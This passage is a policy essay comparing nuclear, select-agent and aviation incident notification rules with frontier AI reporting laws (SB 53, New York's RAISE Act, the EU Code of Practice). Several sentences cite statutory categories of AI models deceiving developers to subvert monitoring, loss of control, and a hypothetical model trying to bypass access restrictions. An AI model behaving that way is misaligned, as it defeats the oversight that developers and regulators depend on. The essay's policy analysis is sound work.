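# Hazard notification in nuclear power, select agent rules and aviation as models for frontier AI

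## What a hazard notification rule does, and what AI developers must report now

Hazard notification is the duty to tell a government body about a danger or an event within a set time. Nuclear reactor operators, laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and airlines have had such duties for decades. The duty is new for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's law took effect in January 2026. Legislators who want to write the next rule, or repair the first ones, can borrow from the three older systems, but these differ considerably, and it is an open question which of them, if any, suits AI.

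If a sensor at a US nuclear reactor running at full power registers low water in a steam generator, the protection system shuts the reactor down, which engineers call a trip. The operator must report the trip to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, even if the equipment worked as designed and no radiation escaped. The NRC requires such reports within one, four or eight hours, depending on the type of event.

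A technician in a university laboratory counts the freezer stock and finds that a vial of a select agent is missing. Select agents are pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer the US government regulates. The laboratory must report the loss, even though someone may have destroyed the vial and forgotten to record it.

Under aviation law's mandatory occurrence reporting, pilots and controllers must report listed events that endangered an aircraft or people, or could have. For example, they must report two airliners passing closer than the separation rules allow, even if both land safely.

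Nobody comes to harm in any of these cases. The AI laws now on the books mostly wait until somebody does.

### The parts of a rule

A notification rule has five parts, and a weakness in one can make the others ineffective: who must report, the trigger (the fact or finding that makes a report due), the deadline and when it starts to run, the body that receives the report, and what that body does next.

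For a reactor the first part is easy, since one licensed company runs the plant. An AI model may pass from the company that trained it to a second that builds it into a product and a third whose customers use it, and news of a failure tends to reach only the companies closest to the customer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A rule that puts the duty on the developer alone therefore needs some way for news of failures to reach the developer.

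The number of days in a reporting deadline can be misleading unless the reader also knows when the count starts. A deadline ten days after an internal investigation ends can fall months after the event, so a deadline fifteen days after discovery usually comes sooner.

Who receives reports affects what people will disclose. Wei and Heim found that in most mandatory systems, a regulator receives the reports and the aim is to hold companies to account. Bodies that cannot punish more often run systems meant for learning. The two aims conflict because someone who expects a fine has reason to keep quiet about a mistake. To address this, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, handed its confidential reporting system to NASA, an agency that doesn't regulate them.

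Follow-up can mean anything from filing the report to sending an inspector. A deadline of a few hours makes little sense if nobody who receives the report is ready to act on it.

### Harm, precursor and finding

Triggers come in three kinds. A harm trigger requires a death, an injury or damage. A precursor trigger covers an event or condition that did no harm but could lead to harm if repeated or left uncorrected. The tripped reactor, the missing vial and the two airliners are all precursors. A finding trigger requires no event. If an engineer recalculates the load on a pipe support and finds that it would fail in an earthquake, that finding alone makes a report due. In AI, the obvious candidate for a finding trigger is a test result showing that a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own safety framework requires stronger safeguards.

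Wei and Heim use a similar scale with one more level. A hazard is a condition of the system, and it becomes a situation once the system comes into contact with an outside environment. If something then happens, it becomes a near miss or a harm event. They call hazards and situations "issues", and near misses and harm events "incidents".

The reporting threshold the law sets determines how many incidents the government learns about. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that near misses in medicine occur up to 300 times as often as harm. Nobody knows whether AI has similar proportions. If it does, a rule triggered only by harm would miss most of the available warnings. A lower threshold would bring in more reports, but one that lets in every product complaint can make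 the few reports that matter hard to find.

### What the law requires of AI developers in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the amendment, as Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

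In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European AI Office's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets specific deadlines, in days, for these reports. The Code is voluntary, and providers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

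| | California Legislature, SB 53 | New York State Senate, RAISE Act | European AI Office, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties from August 2025, Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories that provide models with systemic risk |
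| Trigger | Critical safety incident (four kinds) | The same four kinds | Serious incident that the model led to, directly or indirectly, or that the signatory suspects with reasonable likelihood it led to |
| Clock start and deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; the same 24-hour rule | From awareness of the model's involvement: 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
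| Receiver | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, as in California | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Follow-up | The office reviews the report and may pass it on; penalty of up to $1 million per violation | The same review; up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |

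California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same words, and the words are narrow. Any of these four things counts:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
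- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The statutes define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The statutes are unclear on whether the second kind of incident covers a smaller harm from the same causes, such as three deaths where there might have been sixty.

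So three of the four are harm triggers. Deception is the only precursor on the list, and the developer will be the first to judge whether its two conditions are met.

The nearest AI equivalent of the missing vial is a stolen copy of a model's weights. If the thief has not yet hurt anyone, neither state's incident clause requires the developer to report the theft. The European Code gives the developer five days to report it, because the Code lists the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is injured. California could have used broader wording in its incident clause, since the whistleblower chapter of SB 53 defines the same term to also cover stolen weights that lead to property damage.

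The 24-hour rule has the same gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and every type of critical safety incident except deception requires that some harm has already occurred. A developer that discovers a plot to misuse its model the following week may have other legal duties and strong moral reasons to call the police, but this clause does not require it to.

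Every frontier developer has a duty to report, but in both states the penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue, including affiliates. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still report, but faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't.

Large developers do report findings of hazard to the two state governments, but on a schedule. In California, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. In New York, a developer can request a different schedule, but the state's office must agree to it. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.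 Under these provisions, a developer that learned in January that a model in internal use had reached a dangerous capability could wait until its spring summary to report it.

Company frameworks might fill this gap. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. The framework must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but it does not have to include a commitment to notify the government promptly when a model crosses a threshold. If a company does include one, it becomes legally enforceable, because a company that violates its own framework faces the same penalty of up to $1 million. New York's text has the same provision. A vague aim to share information with governments would be much harder to enforce than a commitment with a deadline.

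The European Code requires more detailed reports but less certainty about the cause. A signatory must report when it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to the harm. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the signatory's response; the root cause analysis can come later.

The Code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", but a near miss does not trigger a report. Signatories include near misses only as data in the file on an incident that did happen. The Code also leaves room for argument about which incidents are serious enough to report, which Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists as an unanswered question.

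The Code's deadlines are easy to confuse with the similar ones in Article 73 of the AI Act. That article applies to high-risk AI systems and generally allows 15 days to report, 10 days if the system may have caused a death, and two days in the most serious cases, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* sets out. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that this will hold in practice.

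The texts also differ in what a report contains. California's form must include the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use, but it need not include the AI model's name. The template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes the name and version of every system involved, its level of autonomy, its connections to outside tools and its known limitations. A short form suits a first warning, and both states let a developer file an amended report when it learns more. But neither state requires an amended report, so an investigator comparing incidents across companies might have little information.

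These reporting requirements could change soon. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's and New York's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In November 2026, California published recommendations for further AI safety laws, including ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). In Utah, by contrast, a bill that would have required incident reports within 15 days died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

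Congress has several proposals for mandatory incident reporting, but none is law, according to Tam, in *United States*. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing incident-reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), although a summary from one of the bill's sponsors says more protective state laws would stand. California and New York have prepared for a federal rule, and each may let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent.

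### What comparisons with other industries recommend

The broadest comparison is the one by Wei and Heim. They reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They sorted each system along seven dimensions:

- the policy goal, learning or accountability;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
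- whether the incident concerns safety, security or rights;
- how far the risk has materialised;
- whether reporting is mandatory;
- whether the reporter stays anonymous;
- what happens after the report.

They offer considerations rather than a detailed plan. Mandatory reporting tends to cover severe harm, and for severe AI incidents they suggest a short notice soon after discovery and details later. Near misses more often go to voluntary channels that do not punish the reporter. A single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, so a government that wants both may need two.

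The evidence from other industries is strongest on vague triggers, which let companies avoid reporting. When the US road safety regulator did not specify which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the fault in question. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their data breach laws, and companies then did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights must result in death or bodily injury to be reportable. Developers may use this condition to avoid reporting in a similar way, though no reported case has tested it yet.

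Wei and Heim are cautious about NASA's aviation reporting programme, the system people most often hold up as a model. It has received more than two million reports since 1975, but NASA's railway programme, built on the same plan, attracted only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and share little, would behave more like airlines than like railroads.

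The study is the best comparison available, but it leaves out select agents and security incidents, in which outsiders attack or steal an AI system. It therefore covers neither a missing vial nor the similar case of stolen model weights. It also includes no cost-benefit analysis, and its cases were chosen by judgement, so it is better evidence of which designs exist than of which ones work.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that AI needs a federated reporting framework, because the lack of a common framework in healthcare left reporting initiatives patchy and inconsistent. Wei and Heim describe the proposal as a single reporting standard that government, industry and non-profit bodies would each apply. Without a single standard, reporting can become fragmented, as in cybersecurity, where 22 federal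 agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. CSET also favours a safety board that would investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents, a function that none of the texts in the table creates.

Other work proposes adverse event reporting, which is used in medicine and transport to collect reports of harm after a product is in use. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, argues for it because many risks of frontier models depend on context and may appear only after release, when pre-deployment tests can no longer help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which SB 53 cites in its findings, similarly argues that a reporting system can reveal new sources of risk without the regulator having to specify the harms in advance, and that the burden on companies is small because it arises only when something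 goes wrong. The Legislature then enacted a closed list of four incidents, which gives up much of the ability to reveal new risks. But a closed list does let companies know exactly what they must report, which is a real advantage given what the carmakers did with a vague one.

There are four views on which model, if any, AI should follow. Supporters of a nuclear model would have developers report defined events and conditions within hours to an expert regulator that can send inspectors. Under a select agent model, developers would report a few grave losses of control, such as stolen weights, upon discovery, whether or not anyone had been harmed. Under an aviation model, developers would report many small occurrences so that the whole industry could learn from them, and people who admitted honest mistakes would be protected. Others think AI should copy none of these models, because each was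 developed for physical equipment or materials whose failures engineers and biologists already understood, and nobody yet understands AI failures that well.

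## The nuclear model: reactor events reported within one, four or eight hours

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not learn of the accident until hours after it began. Eleven months later the agency issued the rule that is now section 50.72 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.72). The 1980 version required operators to report 12 types of significant event within an hour, including a plant in an uncontrolled condition, a reactor that had exceeded a safety limit and an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, a cost-benefit study for a later revision, the agency issued the rule because its decisions about a threat to the public depended heavily on how fast operators told it what was happening.

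Amendments in 1983, 1992 and 2000 replaced the single deadline for all events. They clarified the list of reportable events, dropped several categories, separated emergencies from lesser events, and sorted the lesser events into groups with deadlines of one, four or eight hours. The 1992 changes were minor. In 2000 the NRC aimed to cut reports of events with little or no safety significance and to base each deadline on how soon its staff would need the information to act.

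One of the 2000 changes led to a dispute that AI legislators are likely to have too. The old wording required a report whenever "any engineered safety feature" started up, and the NRC wanted to replace it with a fixed list of systems. Most commenters, nearly all of them utilities, preferred to use each plant's own safety analysis to determine which systems counted, because designs differ and a system that is vital at one plant may matter less at another.

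The NRC refused because the plants' own labels did not reflect risk. Several plants did not classify their emergency diesel generators, which power safety equipment when the grid fails, as engineered safety features, yet most plants classified fuel building ventilation as one. The auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators when the normal supply stops, had the label in newer plants but not in older ones, though it did the same job in both. The NRC expected the fixed list to add some reports about important systems and remove a larger number about unimportant ones.

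SB 53 lets each AI developer set capability thresholds in its own framework. If a later law required developers to report crossing "a threshold" without defining the term further, the reports would vary with the frameworks, much as reactor reports would have varied with the plants' paperwork.

The utilities had more success when they objected to a vague trigger. The NRC had proposed requiring a report whenever a component was "significantly degraded" in a way that could affect similar components. Utilities replied that people would interpret those words very differently, and that utilities would have to screen every component failure to be sure of complying. The NRC narrowed the trigger to a single cause that could have disabled two or more sets of equipment in different safety systems, and excluded normal wear.

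The NRC also used the 2000 revision to decide which events needed a telephone call. Plants no longer had to phone in the start of an emergency service water system, which carries heat away from the plant, because a start does not by itself indicate the kind of disturbance the NRC has to assess quickly. They still had to report it in writing, since NRC staff use the data to estimate how reliable the equipment is.

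### What operators must report, and how fast

The rule in force in July 2026 is *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Each plant has an approved emergency plan that sorts emergencies into classes, the three most serious being alert, site area emergency and general emergency. An operator that declares an emergency of any class first notifies the state or local agencies, since they would have to protect the people nearby. It must then notify the NRC immediately, and within an hour of the declaration.

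The operator must also switch on the Emergency Response Data System within an hour of declaring an alert or a more serious emergency. The system sends live plant readings to the NRC, so the agency's engineers can follow the reactor's condition without taking up control room staff's time.

The other events on the list fall short of an emergency, and only one of them must be reported to the NRC within an hour. That event is a departure from the plant's technical specifications, which are the limits in its licence within which it must run. Another section of the regulations allows this when operators must act immediately to protect the public and see no way to do so within the specifications. Going by the NRC's averages, it happens about once in every 200 years of reactor operation.

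Four kinds of event are due within four hours:

- the operator begins a shutdown that the technical specifications require;
- emergency cooling water enters the reactor's coolant system in response to a real need, or should have entered it;
- the protection system trips the reactor while it is critical, meaning that it is sustaining a chain reaction;
- the operator plans a news release about a matter of health, safety or the environment, or notifies another government agency of it, as it would after a death on the site.

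The words "or should have" in the second item cover the worse case, in which the plant needed emergency cooling and the system did not operate. The fourth item gives the NRC a chance to learn of a matter before journalists ask about it, and has little to do with the state of the reactor.

The eight-hour list is longer:

- the plant or one of its main safety barriers is seriously degraded;
- the plant is in a condition that its safety analysis never covered and that significantly degrades safety;
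- one of the listed safety systems starts up in response to a real plant condition;
- an event or condition could have prevented a safety function, such as shutting the reactor down or removing heat from it;
- a person contaminated with radioactive material has to go to an outside hospital for treatment;
- the plant suffers a major loss of its ability to assess an emergency or to communicate with the outside, for example when a large part of the control room's instruments fail.

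Suppose a technician finds that neither of the two pumps in an emergency cooling system would have run. Nobody needed the pumps, but the system would have failed in an accident, so the operator must report the problem within eight hours. If only one pump was broken and the other could have done the whole job, the operator does not have to report it under this item. Because the rule accounts for redundancy, operators do not have to call the NRC about every faulty part.

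Two more limits reduce the number of reports. Operators do not have to report a safety system that starts as part of a planned test. They have to report a past event by telephone only if it occurred within the three years before its discovery.

After the first call, and for as long as the event lasts, the operator must immediately report any worsening of the plant's condition, any change of emergency class, the results of its assessments and whether its protective measures are working. It must also report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". If the NRC asks, the operator must keep a line open to it continuously.

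### From the control room to the public website

In the earlier example of a reactor that trips on low water in a steam generator, the trip is a four-hour event because the protection system acted while the reactor was critical. A trip caused by a faulty sensor still counts, because this reporting criterion, unlike the one for other safety systems, does not require the signal to be valid. If the water really was low, the auxiliary feedwater system will normally have started too, which is an eight-hour event. The NRC treats such a start as a sign that something disturbed the plant and that its staff should find out what.

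The operator calls the NRC's Headquarters Operations Center on the Emergency Notification System, a dedicated telephone line. If the line is down, the operator must use whatever other means will get the report through as soon as practical. The caller must identify the paragraph of the rule that makes the event reportable. The NRC publishes a worksheet that shows the order in which its officer will ask for information. Operators do not have to fill it in or submit it, as PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* explains, but the NRC warns that calls may take longer without it. The NRC estimates that licensees of all types spend 281.5 hours a year on 563 worksheet responses, or half an hour each.

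At this stage the operator may have no idea why the water fell. The rule does not require an explanation in the first call.

The operations centre then enters the report in a database, emails it to the NRC's managers, technical staff and regional offices, and posts it on the agency's public website, typically by the next business day. *Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024), a paper that Raymond Furstenau sent to the NRC's commissioners as acting executive director for operations, describes this process. Anyone can then read about the trip, including engineers at other plants with the same steam generator.

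If the operator decides a week later that the event did not meet any of the criteria, it can retract the notice. This makes a short deadline easier to meet, because an operator in doubt can report first and check afterwards. The NRC includes retracted notices in its counts because operators spent time on them, so the counts somewhat overstate the number of events that met the criteria. It did not publish a cost for retractions, explaining that their rate had fallen in recent years for the categories it was studying.

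Section 50.73 requires a written licensee event report within 60 days for many of the same events. Written reports take much more work than telephone notices. When a contaminated person is sent to hospital, which currently requires only the telephone notice, the NRC estimated four hours of work for the notice and 80 hours for a written report.

### The case for an AI version

Supporters of a nuclear model for AI want the people who run a system to report serious failures early enough for the government to respond. Unlike the two state laws, section 50.72 mostly covers events that hurt nobody, and it describes them in terms that an operator can check against instruments and logs.

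The reactor trip is the best example. It is reportable because a safeguard that had to act is evidence of an earlier problem. An AI rule could use the same kind of trigger. If a developer's monitoring software halted a model during an attempt to bypass its access restrictions, the developer would report the halt, which is a matter of record. Under SB 53, the developer would first have to judge whether the episode met the law's conditions for deception, and it has an interest in the outcome.

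Other items carry over similarly. A developer whose monitoring of a deployed model stopped working for a day would be in roughly the position of a plant that has lost its control room instruments, because it could not have known whether an incident had occurred. The trigger as narrowed in 2000, for a single cause that could disable several safety systems, might suit AI even better than it suits reactors. Every copy of a model has the same trained parameters, so one method of defeating its safeguards may work wherever customers use it.

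Supporters also value receiving a short notice first and the details later. Wei and Heim suggest the same order for severe AI incidents, though they do not propose that AI copy the reactor rule. The European Code of Practice already follows this order but allows days for the first report. The nuclear rule shows that an industry with complicated machinery can give a first account within hours if the regulator asks for little enough information.

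The duty to report behaviour "that is not understood" is the most attractive part of the rule for AI, but also the easiest to copy badly. Developers often cannot explain why a model did what it did, so a free-standing duty to report everything unexplained would have no limit. Section 50.72 limits the duty by applying it only during an event that the operator has already had to report. An AI law could likewise require a developer that has reported an incident to add whatever it cannot explain about the model's conduct in that incident.

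The NRC's knowledge of the plants is harder to copy. A control room can make its report in one telephone call partly because the NRC licensed the plant and has its safety analysis on file. When the caller names a system, the staff can look up what it does. California's Office of Emergency Services will have the developer's published framework and periodic risk summaries, which is much less. Until a government body knows the models as well as the NRC knows the plants, an AI notice would have to contain more and take longer to write, or the official who received it would have trouble judging how serious the incident was.

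### The NRC's review of its own rule

In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to remove all the notification requirements for non-emergency events. Operators would still have had to report declared emergencies. The NRC took public comments until February 2019, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021).

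The agency's staff were willing to consider part of the request, but they warned in an early NRC paper on the petition that dropping some of the notices could "unacceptably degrade" the agency's awareness of significant events and make its work less open. In July 2021 the commissioners told the staff to go ahead, provided they did not shift operators' work of gathering and passing on information to the NRC's resident inspectors, who are stationed at the plants. The staff also had to stop if the costs exceeded the benefits or if the change would unacceptably degrade the agency's awareness of events.

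In SECY-24-0049, Furstenau's paper of June 2024, the NRC staff proposed dropping six criteria because they judged that the events were unimportant to safety, that they needed no prompt action from the NRC, or that the NRC would learn of them by other routes. The staff also wanted to let operators file some notices through a web portal. The table shows the proposal alongside the average number of notices, which the NRC calculated from data for 2000 to 2022.

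| Event | Deadline | Notices per reactor per year | Staff proposal, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from technical specifications to protect the public | 1 hour | 0.005 | Keep |
| Shutdown required by technical specifications | 4 hours | 0.171 | Keep |
| Emergency cooling water enters the reactor, or should have | 4 hours | 0.045 | Drop |
| Reactor trip while critical | 4 hours | 0.466 | Keep |
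| News release or notice to another agency | 4 hours | 0.527 | Drop |
| Seriously degraded plant or barrier | 8 hours | 0.138 | Keep |
| Condition outside the safety analysis | 8 hours | 0.262 | Keep |
| Start of a listed safety system | 8 hours | 0.478 | Drop |
| Possible loss of a safety function | 8 hours | 0.743 | Drop |
| Contaminated person sent to hospital | 8 hours | 0.032 | Drop |
| Major loss of emergency assessment or communications | 8 hours | 0.778 | Drop |

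These figures add up to about 3.6 notices per reactor per year, and the six criteria marked for removal account for roughly 70% of them. More than a third of the total comes from news releases, notices to other agencies and lost instruments or communications. The industry's argument has some merit, because a large share of the notices sent over a line built for urgent safety news were not about a fault in the reactor.

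The possible loss of a safety function, by contrast, is the clearest precursor on the list. The NRC would no longer receive a telephone call about the two dead pumps, only a written report, perhaps two months later.

The NRC estimated that the change would have a net benefit of about $3.7 million at a 7% discount rate (with a 90% range of $1.6 million to $6.1 million), or $4.7 million at 3%. These figures cover the entire American fleet over the rest of its working life. Without discounting, the benefit is $8.1 million over 1,431 reactor-years, or less than $6,000 per reactor per year. More of the operating savings would go to the NRC than to the industry, which had asked for the change.

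Even this may be too high. On data from 2017 to 2022, the NRC expected operators to send about 2.3 non-emergency notices of all kinds per reactor per year. Yet it calculated the industry's savings as if dropping six criteria would remove 2.6 a year, using averages going back to 2000, so the estimate includes savings on notices that operators had already stopped sending. The cost of a single notice is also modest. One table lists 100 hours for each, but this must be a mistake, because the dollar total beside it implies about eight and a half hours.

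The NRC's study also assigns no value to what the agency or other plants might learn from a prompt notice. It lists "improvement in knowledge", along with public health and accidents, among the matters the change would not affect, so its calculation compares only hours of paperwork. The value of that knowledge may be small, but the study provides no way to tell.

The NRC considered and rejected an option that would have kept all the triggers and allowed more time to report. The estimated net cost to the industry and the agency was about $0.6 million at a 7% discount rate, mostly for new procedures, training and the web portal. Operators would still have had to write every notice, so the longer deadline would have saved almost no work. AI developers who object to the burden of reporting might note that, for reactors at least, the cost depends on how many events are reportable and hardly at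 all on whether the deadline is four hours or a day.

One staff member opposed the proposal in a formal nonconcurrence, the NRC's procedure for recording dissent. The member objected that the change would make the agency less open, that it would move the reporting burden to the resident inspectors, that nobody had shown how the agency could stay aware of events without relying on those inspectors, and that the proposal had not fully considered new reactor designs. Another staff member suggested keeping three of the technical criteria but allowing more time to report. This person also wanted to keep the notice for lost communications, or at least to ask the states before dropping it whether they needed it for their own emergency response.

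Furstenau conceded that headquarters and the public would learn of certain events later, and that the events would no longer appear in the operations centre's database or on the website. But he argued that normal inspections and the written reports would keep the agency sufficiently informed, and that inspectors would have no extra work. The dissenter's argument seems stronger. If a written report can take 60 days, only the inspectors at the plant could tell headquarters about an event in its first week. They might manage this within their existing duties, but the agency would then depend on them for notification that operators currently have to provide.

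Comments on the proposal suggested that Connecticut and Vermont might demand the notices that the NRC would no longer require. Of the two, only Connecticut has an operating reactor site, Millstone, and the NRC assumed that the plant would keep reporting as before and save nothing. If Congress sets a single light standard for reporting AI incidents, states may likewise demand more reports unless Congress forbids it.

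The NRC closed the proposal's docket and merged the proposal into a much broader revision of reactor licensing and oversight, one of many that followed Executive Order 14300, on reform of the agency. The merger moved the due date for the final rule from February 2028 to 23 November 2026, according to the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026).

That date looks optimistic. The NRC had planned to publish the broader proposal in May but did not announce it until September. It allows 30 days for comment, compared with the 60 the staff had intended for the original. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists among the proposal's aims an "update" of the requirements for reporting non-emergency events and clearer rules for reporting defects, but does not identify which criteria would be removed. All six criteria were still in the code on 9 July 2026.

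For AI, the review weakens the case for copying the list unchanged but leaves the case for prompt notice mostly intact. The staff wanted to keep the four- and eight-hour deadlines for reactor trips, degraded barriers and conditions that no safety analysis covered. For the other events, they sensibly asked whether the NRC would act on the news that same day. AI legislators could apply the same test before writing their first list. If an agency could warn other developers within hours that a certain attack defeats their safeguards, the attack should be reported by telephone. If the agency would only file the report, a written account a few weeks later would probably be more useful, because by then the developer might know what went wrong.

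The NRC has also been able to correct its mistakes by rulemaking. It started with 12 events and one deadline, and after more than four decades it is still adding and removing events. California's four critical safety incidents are defined in a statute, so the Legislature would have to pass a new law to change them.

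## The select agent model: reporting theft, loss and release of listed pathogens

A laboratory that holds anthrax must report three kinds of event (theft, loss and release), while a reactor operator must report eleven in addition to declared emergencies. The biological rule is shorter because it covers only where a dangerous material is and who has been exposed to it. That narrow scope also makes it an obvious starting point for a law on stolen AI models.

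### What a laboratory needs before it can notice a loss

People can tell that a vial is missing only if they know how many there were. Much of the select agent regime serves to establish that count, and the duty to notify would achieve little without it.

The select agent rules start with a published list of pathogens and toxins. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists those that threaten people, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) lists those that threaten animals or plants, and the two departments share those that threaten both people and animals. The list includes the Ebola virus, ricin, the foot-and-mouth disease virus, and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, whose annual report for 2024 describes how the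 system works.

A laboratory must register before possessing anything on the list. Its application lists the building, the agents, the planned work and the name of everyone who will have access. Programme staff then inspect the site and, if all is in order, issue a certificate. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations held one. Approval can take years, and one application that the programme approved in 2024 had arrived in 2019.

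The FBI runs a records check on each person who wants access and repeats it every three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. During that year, the FBI identified 18 applicants whom the law barred from access. Each registered organisation also names a responsible official, who must ensure it complies with the rules.

Under the 2005 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, a laboratory must record how much of an agent it acquired and from whom, which freezer holds it, and who took it out, when, and for what purpose. It must also log the date and time whenever anyone enters an area that contains select agents. It needs the select agent programme's approval before sending a vial to another laboratory.

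### What section 73.19 requires

The duty to notify takes up less than a page. For agents that threaten people, it appears in section 73.19 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Notification of theft, loss, or release* (2005). Anyone who discovers a theft or loss must immediately notify CDC or APHIS by telephone, fax or e-mail, and must also notify the appropriate law enforcement agencies. The notice gives the agent and strain, estimates of the quantity and of when it disappeared, the building and room, and the law enforcement agencies that the laboratory has told or intends to tell. A completed report, APHIS/CDC Form 3, must follow within seven calendar days.

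The rule does not define "immediately" in hours. Laboratories must report a theft or loss even if they later recover the material or identify whoever took it. Without this requirement, a laboratory missing a vial would have an incentive to search for a week before reporting the loss, and to report nothing if it found the vial.

A release means one of two things. Either the agent has caused an occupational exposure, or it has escaped the primary barriers of the containment area, such as the ventilated cabinet in which staff handle cultures. The laboratory must again notify CDC or APHIS immediately and send the form within seven days, though this part of the rule does not mention the police. The first notice must contain:

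- the name of the agent and any identifying information, such as the strain;
- an estimate of the quantity released;
- the time and duration of the release;
- the environment it entered, for example the building, the outdoors or the waste system;
- the building and room;
- the number of people potentially exposed;
- what the laboratory has done in response;
- the hazards that the release poses.

The Department of Agriculture has two rules under the same heading, one for animal diseases and one for plant diseases. Both require a laboratory to notify APHIS or CDC immediately of a theft or loss, even if it later recovers the material. Unlike section 73.19, neither requires the same immediate notice to the police, though the plant rule does require the laboratory to list the law enforcement agencies it has notified or intends to notify. The plant rule does not require notice of occupational exposure,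 presumably because plant pathogens rarely infect staff, and it does not require the laboratory to describe the environment into which a pathogen was released.

These rules also apply to unregistered laboratories. For example, a hospital that finds a select agent in a patient's blood sample must report any staff exposure, even though it never applied to hold the agent.

### From a torn glove to a completed form

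Suppose a researcher is moving cultures of *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia, and sees that her glove has torn and the skin underneath is wet. She feels fine and may never fall ill, but the bacteria have probably touched her, so the laboratory should treat the tear as an exposure.

After her glove tears during work with a listed pathogen, a laboratory worker washes her hands and tells the responsible official, who telephones CDC the same afternoon. Within a few minutes, he can supply all eight required facts without knowing why the glove tore: the strain, the amount released (a few drops), the time and duration (about a quarter past two, for under a minute), the environment (indoors), the location (the room number), the number of people exposed (one), the response (washing and a first dose of antibiotics), and the hazard (infection through the skin).

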